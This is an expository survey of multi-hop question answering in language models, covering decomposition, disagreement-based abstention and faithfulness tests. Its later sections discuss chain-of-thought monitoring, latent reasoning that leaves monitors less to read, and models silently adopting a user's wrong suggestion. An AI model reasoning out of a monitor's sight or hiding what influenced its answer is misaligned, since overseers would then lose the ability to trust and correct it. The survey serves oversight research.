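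Systems that search are most likely to miss a fact at the second hop. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured how well a similarity score separates the paragraphs needed to answer a question from those that aren't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On chain questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, this measure was 0.979 for the paragraph that leads to the bridge entity and 0.708 for the paragraph that contains the answer. The paragraph that answers the Temple question is titled "Shirley Temple", a name that doesn't appear in the question.

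Errors in single steps can also look like a failure to combine when a chain is long. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, small models learned to find routes through more and more rooms by training on routes made by joining their own single-room routes. The joining rule was always correct. A model that started with 99.4 percent accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9 percent on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9 percent ended with 19.4 percent.

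Experiments on invented facts indicate that direct answering fails mostly at the second lookup. The model fails to answer the second sub-question inside the network, although the compositionality gap counts this as a failure to compose.

### Combining questions

The case for combining as the weak step is stronger for comparison questions. They usually name everything the model has to look up, which makes asking and searching easier. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, the separation score for comparison questions was 0.974, with almost no difference between the paragraphs. The search system in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) writes all the sub-questions for a comparison in a single call, but for a chain it needs each answer before it can write the next sub-question.

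Missing knowledge still matters a great deal when a question needs many facts. In the main test by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 passed both tests for known facts on only 153 of the 390 questions, and it then failed on 100 of those 153. For this model, unreliable knowledge ruled out more questions (237) than failures to combine facts did (100). However, the tests for known facts are strict, and the model may have answered some of the 237 correctly anyway.

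The 100 failures suggest that small models often combine known facts badly when they have only a few sentences to reason. Some of the failures are scoring errors, and Qwen3's results suggest that longer reasoning would remove many of the rest. The share caused by combining alone remains unknown without a run that supplies gold dates.

The models tested on AgentCoMa still had a large compositionality gap even when they wrote out a chain of thought. Those questions combine everyday knowledge with arithmetic, so the model has to switch between kinds of task partway through, whereas comparing dates only requires listing and sorting them.

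## Using sub-questions to check a model's answer

People usually ask a model questions whose answers they don't know, so they can't compare its reply with a gold answer as an experimenter would. Sub-questions can help them judge the reply by dividing it into smaller claims that are easier to look up. A model that works through the sub-questions also gives a second answer to compare with the first.

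However, correct sub-answers don't guarantee a correct final answer. In *Omanic* (2026), models that had answered every single-hop question correctly averaged only about 60 percent accuracy on the multi-hop questions when they answered directly.

This matters little to someone who has looked up every sub-answer of a chain question, because the last sub-answer is also the final answer. With a combining question, they still have to compare the sub-answers or calculate with them.

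### Right answers with wrong sub-answers

A model can also get a multi-hop question right but one of its sub-questions wrong, the reverse of the compositionality gap. Tang and colleagues measured how often this happened in DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three systems built for HotpotQA. When a system answered the two-hop question correctly, it failed at least one of the two sub-questions 49.8 to 60.4 percent of the time. These figures treat only exact matches with the gold answer as correct. If close matches are also accepted, such as a film's title without the word "film", the range calculated from the published counts is 38 to 49 percent.

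One question asked what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The system correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film alone, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The paragraph with the answer mentions Guns N' Roses close to the year, so a system can find 1999 by matching words without identifying the film. Tang and colleagues noticed that in many such failures, the words around the answer closely resembled those in the second sub-question.

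Skipped hops may not explain all of these failures. The three systems also failed the second sub-question for 16 to 30 percent of the multi-hop questions they had answered correctly, even though that sub-question names the bridge entity and has the same answer. The sub-questions may have been shorter than those the systems were trained on.

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3, a modern language model. The table shows the share of correctly answered two-hop questions for which the model failed the first sub-question but not the second.

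| Language of the question | Both documents in that language | At least one document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% |
| French | 19% | 23% |
| Russian | 12% | 15% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% |

Failures on the second sub-question alone were much rarer, at 5 percent or less. Some of the first-hop failures may be scoring errors, because the first sub-answer is often a name, which can have several spellings in Arabic or Chinese. Gemma also answered in the wrong language more often when the documents and the question were in different languages. The 7 percent for English is therefore probably the most reliable figure in the table.

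### What the first document contributed

If Gemma can't name the bridge entity, it may not have used the first document, which contains it. Meng and colleagues tested this with input erasure. They removed words from the documents and measured how much the model's probability of giving the correct answer fell. They then added up these changes for each document to get its share of the total effect.

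Even when Gemma had failed the first sub-question, the first document accounted for at least a third of the effect, and usually for a larger share than when Gemma had answered both sub-questions correctly. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model uses the first document, but in a way that asking the sub-questions separately doesn't reveal.

Some contribution from the first document was to be expected, because questions that the models could answer with a document missing had already been removed. The test also doesn't show what Gemma took from the first document. It may have identified the bridge entity internally or used other details to find the right sentence in the second document.

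Meng and colleagues then inserted extra documents between the two relevant ones in the same cases. Documents on related topics lowered the scores more than unrelated ones. The model had previously answered all these questions correctly, so almost any change was likely to lower the average, but that doesn't explain why related documents lowered it more. The difference suggests that the model depended on picking out the right first document.

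A model answers a sub-question in a separate prompt with a new computation, which can differ from the one that produced the original answer. A wrong sub-answer is therefore a reason to doubt the final answer, but it doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong or that the model skipped a hop. A correct sub-answer also doesn't prove that the model used that fact to reach its final answer.

### Abstaining when two answers disagree

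A person who doesn't know any of the answers can still use sub-questions to check a model's answer, by seeing whether they lead the model to the same answer as the original question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* calls this disagreement-based abstention.

1. The model answers the whole question directly.
2. In a new prompt, the model answers the sub-questions and reaches a second final answer.
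3. Another model judges whether the two final answers mean the same thing.
4. If they do, the user receives the direct answer. If they don't, the user receives "I don't know".

The method assumes that a model that knows the facts will give the same answer with and without the sub-questions, while a model that is guessing is likely to change its answer. The published rates for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, with all the sub-questions in one prompt, imply roughly the following counts.

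| | Direct answer wrong | Direct answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ, so the system abstains | 77 | 25 | 102 |
| Answers agree | 53 | 127 | 180 |
| Total | 130 | 152 | 282 |

Abstaining raises the accuracy of the answers the user sees from 54 percent to about 71 percent, but it also withholds 25 correct answers.

Two scores summarize such a table. F1 here measures how well the system detects errors, unlike the F1 for word overlap in earlier sections. It combines precision, the share of abstentions where the direct answer was wrong (77 of 102, or 75 percent), with recall, the share of wrong answers that led to an abstention (77 of 130, or 59 percent). With P for precision and R for recall,

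F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which gives 0.66. AUROC is the probability that the method treats a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A method that can't tell them apart scores 0.5. When the only choices are to answer or abstain, AUROC is the average of recall (59 percent) and the share of right answers that the user still receives (84 percent), or about 0.72.

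A simpler check is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is sure, and abstain if it answers no. The table compares the two checks for GPT-5.1, and a combination that abstains if either fails. Each cell gives F1, then AUROC.

| Test | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
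| MuSiQue | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| FRAMES | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.70 |
| CRAG | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.81 |

Disagreement was clearly better on four of the six tests, about equal on Mintaka and worse on CRAG. Asking "are you sure?" also did better on CRAG with the two Gemini models, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Combining the checks helped most on CRAG, where they caught different errors.

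F1 makes the method look better than it is for weak models. Using disagreement, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.91 on MuSiQue, but it answered only 11.7 percent of the questions correctly, so a system that always said "I don't know" would score 0.94. Its AUROC of 0.65 shows that disagreement still partly separates right from wrong answers. For GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, always abstaining would score only 0.42, so the method's 0.70 is a real improvement.

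### What the check costs and what it misses

Checking for disagreement took four model calls and 5.64 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.26 times for asking the model "are you sure?". Most of the extra tokens were input, such as instructions and examples. The model wrote about 2.5 times as much text as for a direct answer.

Unstable answers can also be found without sub-questions, by asking the original question several times. The researchers collected seven answers per question and at first abstained only when no answer had a majority. This missed nearly all of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. They then required the number of matching answers that maximized F1, and results on three tests improved a lot. Checking with sub-questions still did better for three open models, but repetition did better for Gemini 2.5 Pro,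 the only frontier model in this comparison, on both F1 (0.67 against 0.61) and AUROC (0.76 against 0.73). The benefit of sub-questions over repetition is therefore uncertain for the strongest models, though repetition used slightly more tokens.

Neither check catches a wrong answer that the model gives every time. On CRAG, GPT-5.1's two answers differed for only about 40 percent of the questions it had answered wrongly. Its wrong answers to the other 60 percent passed the check, and a user could mistakenly trust them because the two answers agreed.

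A disagreement also doesn't show which answer is right. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answers were wrong in about 67 percent of the disagreements, so looking the answer up is safer than switching to the second one. The tests used verified sub-questions, and faulty ones could cause disagreements that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge.

### Whether the written steps affect the answer

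A model's sub-questions and sub-answers explain its final answer only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached that answer. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they test it by changing the written steps or the prompt and seeing what happens to the answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares a chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model writes and answers the sub-questions in a single call, much like self-ask. In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. A final call receives the original question with all the sub-answers. The experiments used a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice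 questions, including yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA.

They ran three main tests:

- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer from what was left. If it gives the same answer with most of the reasoning missing, it probably didn't rely on those steps.
- **Corruption.** They had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it, then checked whether the final answer changed.
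- **Suggestion.** They added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If the model adopts it without mentioning the suggestion, the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
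| Answers changed by corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to the suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls did best on all three tests but lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with a chain of thought. Accuracy was still slightly higher than the 79.7 percent the model reached when it saw solved examples and answered without reasoning. The suggestion had a smaller effect because the calls that answer the sub-questions don't contain it, so it can influence only the choice of sub-questions and the final answer.

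With sub-questions in one call, the model relied on its written reasoning more than it did with a chain of thought in the corruption test, but it was also more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank this method above a chain of thought by averaging the tests, so the ranking depends on how much weight each test gets.

Sensitivity to changes in the reasoning is also an imperfect sign of faithfulness. The model could answer most of these questions without reasoning, so if it gives the same answer after its reasoning is truncated, it may only be because it already knew the answer. If a mistake in the steps changes the answer, the model is using those steps, but a wrong sub-answer is then also more likely to make the final answer wrong.

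In another of their tests, users described their views before asking for an opinion. The model disagreed with the user in 14.7 percent of cases with separate calls and 4.7 percent with a chain of thought, where about 50 percent would suggest no bias towards the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement mainly to badly written sub-questions, which left out the information the model needed to work out the user's views, so they don't count it as evidence of greater faithfulness.

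The study covered only one model, which is now old. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews later attempts to make written reasoning more faithful and warns that each improves a particular proxy for faithfulness, so the gains may not carry over to other tests. It also describes ways to check the tests, for example with tasks where the model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed. Until such checks cover decomposition, the 2023 results are good evidence that separate calls make the answer depend more on the written steps, but weaker evidence that these steps fully explain it.

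### Splitting a question among helpers

An overseer who can't judge a difficult answer might split the question into parts, give each part to a different helper, and check the parts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues relate their work to this idea through the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people or models can divide tasks into small, mostly independent parts. They also cite a 2018 method by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei that answers questions by breaking them down, then trains the model to give the resulting answers itself.

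Checking each sub-answer doesn't check how the model combines them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that in the final call the model can still ignore sub-answers that don't fit its bias, though they expect this to matter less than bias in the reasoning itself. Even with separate calls, the model lost 9.2 points of accuracy to the user's suggestion, which is consistent with this. In some of their examples, the sub-answers supported more than one answer choice and the model picked one without explaining why, so an overseer could verify every sub-answer and still not know whether to trust the result.

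For short questions, an overseer can combine the sub-answers personally, since Su and colleagues found that people rarely make mistakes at this step. Comparing two dates is easy, but a task with hundreds of sub-answers may need a model to combine them too. If the final answers then become training data, as in the 2018 method, a model can also learn from errors in the combining step.

### Reasoning that is not written down

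Reading a model's reasoning helps with oversight only if the model writes down the steps that matter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* explains why two-hop questions seemed relevant here. If a model can't combine even two facts without writing out its reasoning, it would probably also have to write out the much longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm, and a monitor could read it.

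The experiments weakened this argument because models sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one in a single pass. Later models, especially GPT-6 Astra, also seem better at answering directly. As this ability improves, a model can leave more intermediate steps unwritten, which gives a monitor less to read.

This doesn't show that a model can plan a harmful task without writing anything down. Such a task may take many more steps than a factual question, and the model may have to react to events it can't predict. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* therefore recommends testing oversight directly, by giving models realistic tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning. The test would show whether the monitor catches misbehavior, which accuracy on two-hop questions can't establish.

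*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines models that reason in internal states instead of written steps, a design meant to make long reasoning more efficient. A monitor can't read these states as text, but it can use a trained classifier to look for warning signs in them, or translate them into words with the logit lens or a decoder trained for the purpose. Translation may miss important steps, as the logit lens may have done with the film directors in Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions.

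Disagreement-based abstention compares only final answers, so it can flag an unreliable answer even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning, but it can't show why the model gave that answer.
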